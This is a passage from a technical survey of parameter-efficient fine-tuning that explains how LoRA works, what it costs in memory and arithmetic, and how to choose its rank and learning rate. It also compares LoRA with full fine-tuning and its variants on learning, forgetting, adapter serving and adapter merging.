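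BitFit scored higher than full fine-tuning on the test with 2,500 training examples (73.2 against 71.9) but lower on those with 364,000 (85.4 against 87.5) and 393,000 (84.4 against 85.5). Ben-Zaken and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained on growing portions of a question-answering dataset. Bias terms also seem to be an unusually good choice of parameters to train, since training the same number of randomly chosen parameters in the smaller BERT lowered the average score from 82.4 to 78.5.

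BitFit can't be applied directly to newer models such as Llama, which have no bias terms to train. To test it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) had to add bias terms to the query and value calculations. On these models, BitFit is therefore no longer purely a selective method, and it needs slightly more computation at run time.

### How the methods compare on a newer model

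Belanec and colleagues tested seven PEFT methods on 27 datasets covering language understanding, maths and code. One of them, layer-normalisation tuning, trains only the factors that rescale vectors between the model's parts. Houlsby and colleagues had found this method too weak on BERT. Belanec and colleagues' published averages differ by up to four points from the averages of the individual scores in their paper, but the ranking of the methods is the same.

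| Method | Trained parameters | Published average | Average of the 27 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 14,680,064 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Layer-normalisation tuning | 266,240 | 77.8 | 75.6 |
| BitFit | 163,840 | 75.3 | 74.9 |
| IA3 | 196,608 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| P-tuning | 53,130,752 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| Prompt tuning | 409,600 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Prefix tuning | 34,177,536 | 45.9 | 41.9 |
| Base model, no training | 0 | not given | 56.6 |

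All three trained-prompt methods did worse on average than the untuned model. This probably doesn't refute the early papers, because Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method and acknowledge that they did little hyperparameter tuning. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3 for prompt tuning. The two teams used different optimisers, so the rates are not directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that the prompt vectors barely moved from their starting values. The low rate may also have hurt IA3, whose best rate in the brain-activity study was 0.01. IA3 also had fewer parameters than its original design would give it. The count is consistent with a version that rescales the feed-forward layer's output instead of the widened vector inside it.

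The benchmark does show that trained prompts are a poor choice for someone who doesn't tune these methods. P-tuning scored zero on three of the datasets. Belanec and colleagues attribute such scores mostly to models that had collapsed into giving the same answer every time.

Training did not help everywhere, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every method scored below the base model's 79.2%. LoRA got 69.1%, and IA3, BitFit and layer-normalisation tuning each got 68.3%. Similar losses from such different methods suggest that the training data or procedure was the cause. Prompt tuning lowered the score least, to 73.6%, perhaps because it changed the model least.

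### Why almost every public adapter is a LoRA

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, a study of how adapters affect safety and fairness, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) counted the adapters on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Of the 834,963 models for which they collected metadata, 49,982 had a valid adapter configuration file.

| Method | Adapters |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 48,007 |
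| Prompt tuning | 640 |
| Prefix tuning | 608 |
| P-tuning | 448 |
| IA3 | 100 |

LoRA accounts for 96% of the adapters counted. The count covers only adapters in the format of Hugging Face's PEFT library, so it probably misses BitFit and most bottleneck adapters, which people usually train with a different library. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) used a smaller, more recent sample and found that, of 20,834 model descriptions that mentioned exactly one PEFT method, 98.4% mentioned LoRA.

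There are good technical reasons for this. LoRA had the highest average in the PEFT-Bench comparison, and engineers can merge it into the model's weights, so it need not slow the model down. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) adds that trained prompts do not directly adapt the feed-forward layers, where researchers often suppose models store facts, and that users with more resources can increase LoRA's capacity by raising its rank.

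Software support matters at least as much. *PEFT-FACTORY* (Belanec, Srba and Bielikova, 2025) found that none of the eight popular fine-tuning programs it examined offered bottleneck adapters, trained prompts or selective methods. Taraghi and colleagues had to omit prefix tuning from their experiments because the library they used did not support it for some models. According to Hugging Face, vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, loads only LoRA adapters, although the PEFT library can now convert some other types into LoRA's format. Hugging Face also suggests that LoRA's popularity is self-reinforcing, since its early start brought more tutorials and better tools, which attracted more users.

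Layer-normalisation tuning came within about two points of LoRA while training one fifty-fifth as many parameters, yet it is not among the five most common methods on Hugging Face. Accuracy alone therefore does not explain LoRA's 96% share.

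## How low-rank adaptation works

Fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W into W + ΔW. In full fine-tuning, every entry of ΔW can take any value. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, bet that the change a new task needs is usually much simpler than that, and they built it from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W turns a vector of k entries into a vector of d entries, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α is a constant that the engineer sets before training.

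Each row of A measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input vector. The model adds the matching column of B to the output in proportion to that measurement. A row and its column form a channel, and BA is the sum of all r channels. A rank-16 adapter can therefore detect 16 patterns per matrix and change the output in 16 directions, while full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could use up to 4,096 directions. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. Their tasks were fairly simple by today's standards, such as turning questions into database queries and summarising short conversations.

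### What training changes

Training starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. W stays frozen throughout. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would compute for W, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

$$\nabla_B = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G$$

B is zero at the first step, so the gradient for A is also zero and only B changes. A starts to learn at the second step. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA as a gradient compressor, because A compresses the large gradient G into a much smaller one. The training program can compute the small gradients without computing G.

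### Counting parameters and arithmetic

A LoRA adapter of rank r has r(d + k) parameters for each d × k matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 trained parameters, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. The share varies with the shape of the matrix, as the counts for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B show.

| Matrix | Weights | LoRA parameters at rank 16 | Share |
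|---|---|---|---|
| Query, attention output (each) | 16,777,216 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| Key, value (each) | 4,194,304 | 81,920 | 1.95% |
| Feed-forward (each of three) | 58,720,256 | 294,912 | 0.50% |

Over 32 layers this comes to about 42 million parameters, or 0.5% of the model.

The saving in arithmetic is much smaller. Thinking Machines counts the multiply-adds that one token requires for an N by N matrix. The forward pass computes y = Wx, which takes N². The backward pass takes another N² to carry the error signal back to the previous layer, and a further N² to compute the gradient of W. Full fine-tuning therefore costs 3N². LoRA still has to do the first two steps, but it skips the third. It adds the same three steps for A and for B, at NR each (R is the rank), which makes 6NR:

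$$\frac{2N^2 + 6NR}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2R}{N}$$

At N = 4,096, the ratio is 67.4% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256, and LoRA would stop saving arithmetic at a rank of about 683. The count leaves out the matching of queries with keys, which takes the same amount of arithmetic under both methods and so makes LoRA's relative saving smaller on long texts.

He and colleagues write that, contrary to popular belief, LoRA adds arithmetic in training. That is true of the forward pass, but by this count, skipping gradients saves more arithmetic than LoRA adds at ordinary ranks. Measured speeds are mixed. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, found similar step times for the two methods when they trained Llama-3.1-8B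 on maths problems by reinforcement learning. They used rank 256, and in reinforcement learning the model also has to generate answers, which LoRA does not speed up.

### Where the memory saving comes from

With a rank-16 adapter on every matrix in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen weights still take 16 GB, but the adapter, its gradients and its Adam moments together take only about 0.5 GB. Full fine-tuning takes 96 GB, so the adapter saves about 80 GB, of which 64 GB would have held Adam's moments.

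Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut GPT-3's training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of the model's weights at 16 bits. In the test by Chen and colleagues, full fine-tuning used a little over twice as much memory as LoRA, rather than six times as much. They used a high rank, and activations take up memory under both methods. LoRA also helps when training is spread over several machines, because they exchange far fewer gradients.

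### Merging, and the cost of not merging

After training, an engineer can compute W + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W, so the adaptation adds no computation at run time. Bottleneck adapters cannot be merged into the existing weights this way. Hu and colleagues found that they slowed GPT-2 by 2–3% on large batches and by 21–30% when the model handled one short text at a time.

Without merging, the server computes Wx and B(Ax) separately and adds them. This takes 2NR extra multiply-adds per matrix, which is 0.78% more at rank 16 and 6.25% more at rank 128. The real slowdown can be much larger. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-weight Llama model took 2.7 times as long to read a 2,000-token prompt with a rank-128 adapter as with a rank-8 one. The extra arithmetic would explain a gap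 of only about 6%, so most of the difference presumably comes from how the software loads and schedules the small matrices. The gap was much smaller while the model generated its answer, when the main limit is how fast weights can be read from memory.

### Choosing the rank and α

A higher rank gives the adapter more capacity but makes it larger and slower to serve unmerged. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested ranks from 8 to 128 on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, using 5,000 training examples from each of two customers of their company, Baseten. Log loss at rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than at rank 64. Rank 32 came within 0.003 nats of rank 64 with half the parameters. Rank 128 improved on rank 64 by less than 0.001 nats in three of the four cases and was slightly worse in the fourth. These differences are small,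 and O'Neill and colleagues did not check whether they affected answer quality.

Larger datasets need adapters with more capacity. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of its training service, offers a very rough rule that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as the answers it learns from have tokens. By this rule, a rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B would be enough for about 84,000 answers of 500 tokens each. The service's default rank is 32.

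The constant α scales the whole update, so its effect overlaps with that of the learning rate. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is, so doubling α and halving the learning rate of B leaves training unchanged. Thinking Machines uses this kind of argument to show that four settings (α, the learning rates of A and B, and the size of the random initial values in A) amount to two: how far the model moves in its first steps and how many steps it takes to change A substantially.

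Tuning α separately is therefore rarely worthwhile. Hu and colleagues set it to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. O'Neill and colleagues found α = 32 best at rank 64, but they kept the learning rate fixed, so their result shows that 32 works well with that learning rate, not that it is the best value in general.

### Why dividing by the rank steadies the learning rate

Doubling the rank doubles the number of channels, and at the first step each channel moves the output by the same expected amount as before. Without a correction, the output would move twice as far. The factor 1/r turns the sum over channels into an average, so the expected first step is the same at every rank. Thinking Machines found early learning curves so similar across ranks that its researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank. In longer runs, the best learning rate still changed by less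 than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument beyond the first step. Let c be the whole multiplier in front of BA, n the width of the matrix and η the learning rate. In one step each entry of A moves by about η, which can change a channel's reading of an n-entry input by about ηn. The entries of B also move by about η, and the r channels add up. The output therefore changes by about η²crn. Training is fast but stable when this change is neither huge nor negligible, which gives

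$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{c\,r\,n}}$$

With c = 1/r, the best learning rate does not depend on the rank. With a constant c, it falls with the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it. Chen and colleagues confirmed both patterns on language, vision and image-generation models, usually to within a factor of two. The theory uses a simplified version of Adam and assumes that only one layer is trainable, so it predicts how the best rate changes but not its exact value. A drawback of c = 1/r in their tests was that training diverged at learning rates only slightly above the best one.

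### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

Thinking Machines compared learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 steps, it suggests a factor of about 15, based on anecdotal evidence. One reason for the difference is that B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and the effective learning rate starts low and rises during training.

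O'Neill and colleagues found a larger factor. Across nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the best LoRA learning rate was always 0.001, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they tried rates roughly a factor of three apart, so 10 and 33 are neighbouring points on their grid. Their runs were also short, and they lowered the learning rate gradually during training, while Thinking Machines kept it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues used a constant rate, 0.001 did clearly worse than the same peak rate with a gradual decrease, while at 0.0003 the two schedules performed about equally.

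No one has fully explained why the best learning rate for LoRA is ten times that for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tried to derive the ratio and got the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B and would vary from model to model. Chen and colleagues have a partial explanation. In full fine-tuning, each entry of W moves by about the learning rate η, and each output entry sums n products, where n is the model's width, so the best rate is proportional to 1/n. For standard LoRA, the best rate is proportional to 1/√n, which is larger. By this reasoning, the ratio should double when a model is four times as wide, but Thinking Machines found that it stayed the same.

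In the most informative experiment, Chen and colleagues initialized B with random values and A with zeros, and used a multiplier of 1. The best learning rate for LoRA then matched the best rate for full fine-tuning on most of their models. The usual gap between the two rates therefore seems to come from LoRA's standard initialization and scaling, not from its low rank.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, people often make the mistake of keeping their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA, then conclude that LoRA works poorly. Setting the rate too high is worse. O'Neill and colleagues had 38 runs at 0.003 that ended no better than the untrained model. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered more than any other setting for both LoRA and its variants.

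### Which layers to adapt

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same. Thinking Machines got much better results with adapters on the feed-forward matrices, and adding attention adapters on top brought no further gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward adapters at rank 128 learned better than attention-only adapters at rank 256, although they had slightly fewer parameters (about 240 million versus 250 million), so parameter count does not explain the difference. Thinking Machines tentatively suggests that the layers with the most weights have the most influence on how a model changes early in fine-tuning, so LoRA can imitate full fine-tuning only if it covers them. Most training libraries let users choose which layers to adapt, and adapting all of them is now the safer default.

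### Serving many adapters at once

A server that merges an adapter into the model's weights can run only that version of the model. Hu and colleagues suggested switching tasks by subtracting one adapter's BA and adding another's, but the server still can't process requests for different versions at the same time.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) leaves the adapters unmerged instead. The server computes Wx, which takes most of the computation, for all requests together, then adds each request's own B(Ax). It keeps the adapters in main memory and copies only those the current batch needs to the GPU. With Llama-7B on a single 80 GB GPU, it handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Using a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter gave 2.04 requests per second with five adapters, and the copies did not fit in memory with 100. Merging was faster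 with only one adapter, but slower with more than two because of the time spent switching adapters.

Swapping an adapter is fast. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) loads one from main memory in about 2 milliseconds, while generating a single token takes about 30. The system had 12 times the throughput of the serving systems of the time and added about 2 milliseconds per token.

Production systems need both approaches. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a company with more than a thousand adapters in production, and found that the five busiest adapters on one popular base model received over 70% of the requests. They suggest merging such adapters and giving each its own servers, while the rest share a base model. Sharing works less well when the ranks differ, because the software sizes its work for the largest rank in the batch. When rank-8 and rank-128 requests shared a server, the slowest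 5% of rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than when the server handled only rank-8 requests. Grouping adapters by rank avoids much of this delay.

### Combining several adapters in one model

Adapters served side by side don't interfere with each other, because each request uses only one. Adding several into the same weights to combine their skills is riskier. The combined matrix is W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …, where each Δ is one adapter's (α/r)BA. Each adapter was trained without the others, and a coding adapter's output on a maths question is usually not zero, so it disturbs the calculation.

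Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters (for maths, code, general language and medicine) to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Multiplying every adapter by 0.5 before adding them raised the scores to 70.5% and 56.1%. None of the four adapters improved GSM8K on its own, not even the maths one, so halving them mostly limited the damage.

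Some of the damage in such experiments comes from faulty adapters. An adapter stores a change to one particular W, so it is meaningless on another model, even one with matrices of the same shape. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter listed for Llama-3.1 but trained on Llama-3. It loaded without an error, and including it raised the loss on GSM8K from about 9 points to about 22. Another public adapter was so close to zero that it did nothing. Of 80 public adapters picked at random, only 7.5% had a declared base model that matched exactly and made a non-trivial change to the weights. Testing each adapter alone before combining them would catch many of these problems.

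Adapters that work well individually also interfere with each other when merged. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, a 2026 study of adapters that each store the contents of documents, merged exactly the adapters needed for each question, so no relevant information was missing. Answers were best with one adapter and got steadily worse as the number rose to five.

There are two main ways to reduce interference. An adapter has no effect on an input x if Ax = 0, so one approach is to restrict A before training to directions that the other tasks rarely use. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) reports substantial gains from such a restriction on eight datasets. The restriction works best for people who train all the adapters themselves, since applying it to finished adapters can weaken them. The other approach is to weight the adapters separately for each input, as in *LoRA on the Go*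 (2025), where irrelevant adapters get a weight close to zero. Interference was not a major problem there even with 20 adapters selected at a time. But the mixture changes with every input, so an engineer cannot merge the adapters in advance, and inference takes more computation.

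## Low-rank adaptation against full fine-tuning: learning, forgetting and variants

LoRA lets each weight matrix change in only a few directions, and early comparisons gave conflicting results on how much this hurts performance. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) note in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on text classification and chat but fell behind on harder tasks such as writing code. Later experiments explain much of the conflict by showing that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning when the adapter is large enough for the training data and the learning rate is suitable. But two models that learn a task equally well can forget very different amounts, so researchers have to measure forgetting separately.

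### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction-following dataset (Tulu3) and a reasoning dataset (OpenThoughts3), using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. For each combination, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best, so that the choice of rate didn't favor either method. They compared the methods by log loss.

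High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning produced nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. On a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, so small gaps may be random.

Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to the adapter's capacity. A typical log loss on fine-tuning data is about 0.69 nats, or one bit, per token, so memorising a dataset takes at most about one bit per token. Earlier research on synthetic data found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter. By this estimate, an adapter could memorise about two tokens per parameter, twice as many as Thinking Machines' rule of thumb for choosing the rank allows. The estimate is crude because the two-bit figure applies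 to very long training and doesn't measure how fast an adapter learns, and because learning a general skill takes less capacity than memorising every example of it.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning. A crude estimate of capacity helps explain why. Memorising that much text could take 20 billion bits, but a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly larger model, has 0.7 billion parameters and can store only about 1.4 billion bits. Most fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, and LoRA is at much less of a disadvantage on them.

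Limited capacity is not the only reason LoRA can do worse than full fine-tuning. When Thinking Machines trained on only 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA did worse at large batch sizes (the number of examples processed before each update), and a higher rank did not help, probably because the product BA is harder to optimise than a full matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, and at a batch size of 32 the gap was small and shrank during training, so few users need to accept the worse results seen with large ones.

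Attention-only LoRA also did worse than feed-forward LoRA on a small dataset and in reinforcement learning, where capacity does not limit performance. Older studies that adapted only the attention matrices therefore probably understate what LoRA can do.

### Why rank 1 can be enough for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, even at rank 1, when Llama-3.1-8B was trained this way on two sets of maths problems. In a larger experiment, Qwen3-8B learned almost identically with low-rank LoRA, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the resulting models did about equally well on competition problems from outside the training data. LoRA worked over a wider range of learning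 rates than full fine-tuning.

One explanation is that the training supplies very little information. The run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If each mark provides one bit, the whole run provides

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1\ \text{bit} = 320{,}000\ \text{bits}$$

A rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 2.6 million parameters (Thinking Machines rounds this to 3 million), roughly eight times the number of bits. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, provides about one bit per answer token.

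The one-bit figure assumes the usual training method, policy gradient, which updates the model by the gradient of an answer's log-probability, multiplied by a score for how much better the answer did than the others for that problem. The program could compute the gradient without knowing whether the answer was right, so only the score carries information about the task, and a right-or-wrong mark holds at most one bit. A mark out of 100 could hold up to 6.7 bits, which would raise the total to about 2.1 million bits, still less than the number of parameters. The estimate doesn't apply to methods that learn from more than a score, such as training the model to predict the results of its actions.

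The argument also shows only that a rank-1 adapter has room for what the model learns in the run. The evidence that training succeeds at rank 1 comes from the experiments, which cover models of about 8 billion weights. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model trained on about 5.3 million answers.

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. In its experiments, teaching maths to Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 11.6 points with a rank-8 adapter and 12.3 points with full fine-tuning.

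### What the model forgets

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting as the fall in a model's average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming instructions, the model averaged 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA. Guessing would average about 33%, because two of the tests offer four options and one offers two, so LoRA's margin above chance was about twice as large. The difference was much smaller at the end of instruction training in maths, where full fine-tuning scored 55.9% and rank-256 LoRA 56.7%. Forgetting generally increased with longer training and, for LoRA, with higher rank.

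Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns just as much. They compared the two methods using RoBERTa, a small 2019 language model, on six classification tasks that both learned equally well, and measured forgetting by the loss on a sample of the text used for pretraining.

They then looked at how the two methods change the weights, using the singular value decomposition. This splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

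$$W = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part works like a channel of a LoRA adapter, with vᵢ as the input pattern, uᵢ as the output direction and the singular value sᵢ as the strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing strong parts. LoRA often added new strong parts whose directions were unlike any in the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. Among the ten strongest directions in each matrix, they found many intruders after LoRA and almost none after full fine-tuning. Intruders appeared in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256 and were gone at rank 2,048 in the maths model.

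Models with more intruders tended to forget more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, while the correlation in the Llama-2-7B models was weaker, at 0.59. Neither model showed a significant link between intruders and accuracy on the new task. High learning rates produced so many intruders that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. LoRA also forgot much more with the constant α fixed at 8 than with α set to twice the rank, although it learned the task equally well.

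To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of the fine-tuned models. In a Llama-2-7B maths model, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. These results are good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting.

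LoRA can lose its advantage over several rounds of fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting a new one for the next task. The LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model, especially at low ranks, and intruder dimensions accumulated with each task. Keeping a separate adapter for each task can avoid this.

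### Ways to reduce forgetting

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes one remedy, LaLoRA, which adds a training penalty for moving away from the base model, based on an estimate of which changes would do the most damage. It cut the loss of the original abilities by roughly 4 percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA. A stronger penalty reduces forgetting further but makes the model learn more slowly or learn less. The estimate needs text to stand in for the original training data, and a broader selection worked better.

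A simpler remedy is to weaken the adaptation after training. For LoRA, this means multiplying the whole update by a number below one. Huang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning often goes too far, so weakening the update recovers general ability and keeps most of the new skill. In one experiment with orthogonal fine-tuning, a variant that rotates the weights, reducing the strength of the rotations raised the maths score from 46.9% to 48.1%. The general score rose from 44.4% to 47.5%, compared with 47.0% before fine-tuning. Stopping training earlier did not have the same effect. The best strength varies, so users need to try several values on questions that aren't in the final test.

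Forgetting also depends on the type of training. Huang and colleagues measured general ability as the average score on tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B maths by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, this score fell by 12.7 points with full fine-tuning and by 7.8 points with rank-8 LoRA. With reinforcement learning, it rose slightly under both methods. A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so its usual behaviour changes less. The benefit of reinforcement learning was less consistent on medical questions, where Qwen2.5-7B's general score fell by about 4 points with either method.

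Continuing reinforcement learning from step 200 to step 500 also reduced the share of maths problems that a LoRA model solved in at least one of 64 attempts, from 76.7% to 73.8%, although its accuracy on a single attempt rose. The share fell more with full fine-tuning, from 78.6% to 73.6%.

### What the variants change

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA. PiSSA and MiLoRA change the starting values of B and A. PiSSA builds them from the components of W with the largest singular values and freezes the rest of W, so training acts on the directions the model already uses most. MiLoRA uses the components with the smallest singular values instead, so that training interferes less with the important ones. With both methods, the model starts out identical to the base model.

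DoRA changes the formula by separating each row of the weight matrix into a length and a direction:

$$W' = \mathrm{diag}(m)\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(W + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)$$

Here N scales each row to length one, and the trained vector m sets the new lengths, so the low-rank update only has to change the directions.

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies W by a trained matrix instead of adding something to it, giving W′ = WR. R is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, and W′ has the same singular values as W. R consists of small blocks along its diagonal, which limits the number of parameters. HRA instead builds R from a series of reflections. Both methods aim to preserve the model's abilities by preserving the structure of its original weights.

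VeRA keeps adapters very small by sharing random, frozen A and B matrices across layers and training only the vectors that scale them, about 1.4 million parameters for Qwen2.5-7B at rank 256. KeepLoRA is designed to prevent forgetting by keeping the update away from the strongest directions in the original weights. LoRA-GA computes its starting values from the first gradient of the new task.

Papers introducing variants of LoRA have often reported large gains. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) cites improvements of around 10% on GSM8K for PiSSA and 37.2% on commonsense questions for DoRA, each from the paper that introduced the method.

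### How the variants compare after tuning

Lee and colleagues compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA, trying up to 16 learning rates for each. The models had between 0.6 and 13 billion weights, and the tasks covered commonsense questions, maths, code and following instructions. On the smallest model, at rank 128, the best maths scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. They then tested four of the variants on larger models, where the gaps were 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gap they found was 2.15 points, on coding at rank 4.

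The table shows why using a single learning rate is misleading. It gives the maths accuracy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, at rank 128 and batch size 64, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 9.2% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 17.7% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| Best of all 12 rates | 20.5% | 20.8% | 20.7% |

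PiSSA appears to beat LoRA by 3 points at a learning rate of 0.0002 and to lose by 4 points at 0.0011, but the two methods' best scores are almost the same.

PiSSA works best with a lower learning rate than LoRA because of its starting point. Lee and colleagues found that the loss curved about ten times as sharply there as at LoRA's starting point. Sharper curvature makes a large step more likely to overshoot, so the best learning rate is lower. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's best rate was about a tenth of LoRA's. For LoRA-GA, the curvature was up to 100 times as high as for LoRA, and the best rate was about one-eighteenth of LoRA's.

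He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments covering 20 variants and 22 tasks, including image classification. With suitable settings, LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Lee and colleagues point out that this study tested only one size of language model, with a fixed rank and training length, while their own study varies all three.

Some variants may have a small advantage over LoRA. In the tests on Gemma-3-1B, DoRA was about one point ahead of LoRA at rank 8, and PiSSA did worse than LoRA at low ranks but slightly better at high ones. The LoRA-One paper reports a gain of about 2% even after trying many learning rates for both methods, though Lee and colleagues did not test LoRA-One. Their experiments and conclusion do not cover forgetting, and they suggest that some variants may still be useful for that.

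### Does orthogonal fine-tuning forget less?

Huang and colleagues concluded that OFT offers the best balance between learning and forgetting. They trained models on either 50,000 worked maths solutions or 23,000 medical examples, and compared methods with similar numbers of trained parameters. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B after maths training.

| Method | Trained parameters | Maths | General ability |
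|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.61 billion | +15.3 | −12.7 |
| OFT | 17.6 million | +11.6 | −2.6 |
| PiSSA | 20.2 million | +9.2 | −22.2 |
| MiLoRA | 20.2 million | +7.3 | −9.4 |
| LoRA | 20.2 million | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| DoRA | 21.6 million | +7.0 | −6.7 |
| KeepLoRA | 20.2 million | +5.2 | −3.2 |

OFT looks far better than the others, but Li and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all the PEFT methods and trained each configuration only once. The methods need different rates, so a shared rate favours whichever method it suits. The shared rate may also explain why, on the other model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, PiSSA's maths score fell from 27.8% to 0.7% and LoRA at every rank left the model worse at maths than before training.

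The results also vary in a way that suggests chance. When OFT had twice as many parameters, its loss of general ability grew from 2.6 to 11.0 points, and its lead over LoRA with a similar number of parameters almost disappeared. LoRA lost 12.1 points at rank 16 but only 8.8 at rank 32. Three of the seven researchers had helped invent OFT, which makes independent tests more valuable.

LoRA probably trails full fine-tuning in the table because its adapters had too few parameters for the training data. A rule of thumb is that an adapter needs at least one parameter per token, so an adapter with 20 million parameters would suit 50,000 solutions only if they averaged about 400 tokens or fewer, and reasoning solutions are often longer. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 narrowed the gap in maths from 8.2 points to 5.3.

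Li and colleagues compared six methods more carefully. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of maths or code, with similar numbers of parameters for every method. They tried five learning rates for each, chose the best on separate questions, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They measured forgetting as the rise in log loss on FineWiki. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, using the largest adapters for maths and the only adapter size tested for code.

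| Method | GSM8K (maths) | Forgetting after maths (nats) | HumanEval+ (code) | MBPP+ (code) | Forgetting after code (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 71.9% | 0.049 | 37.0% | 54.8% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 72.0% | 0.051 | 37.8% | 56.1% | 0.014 |
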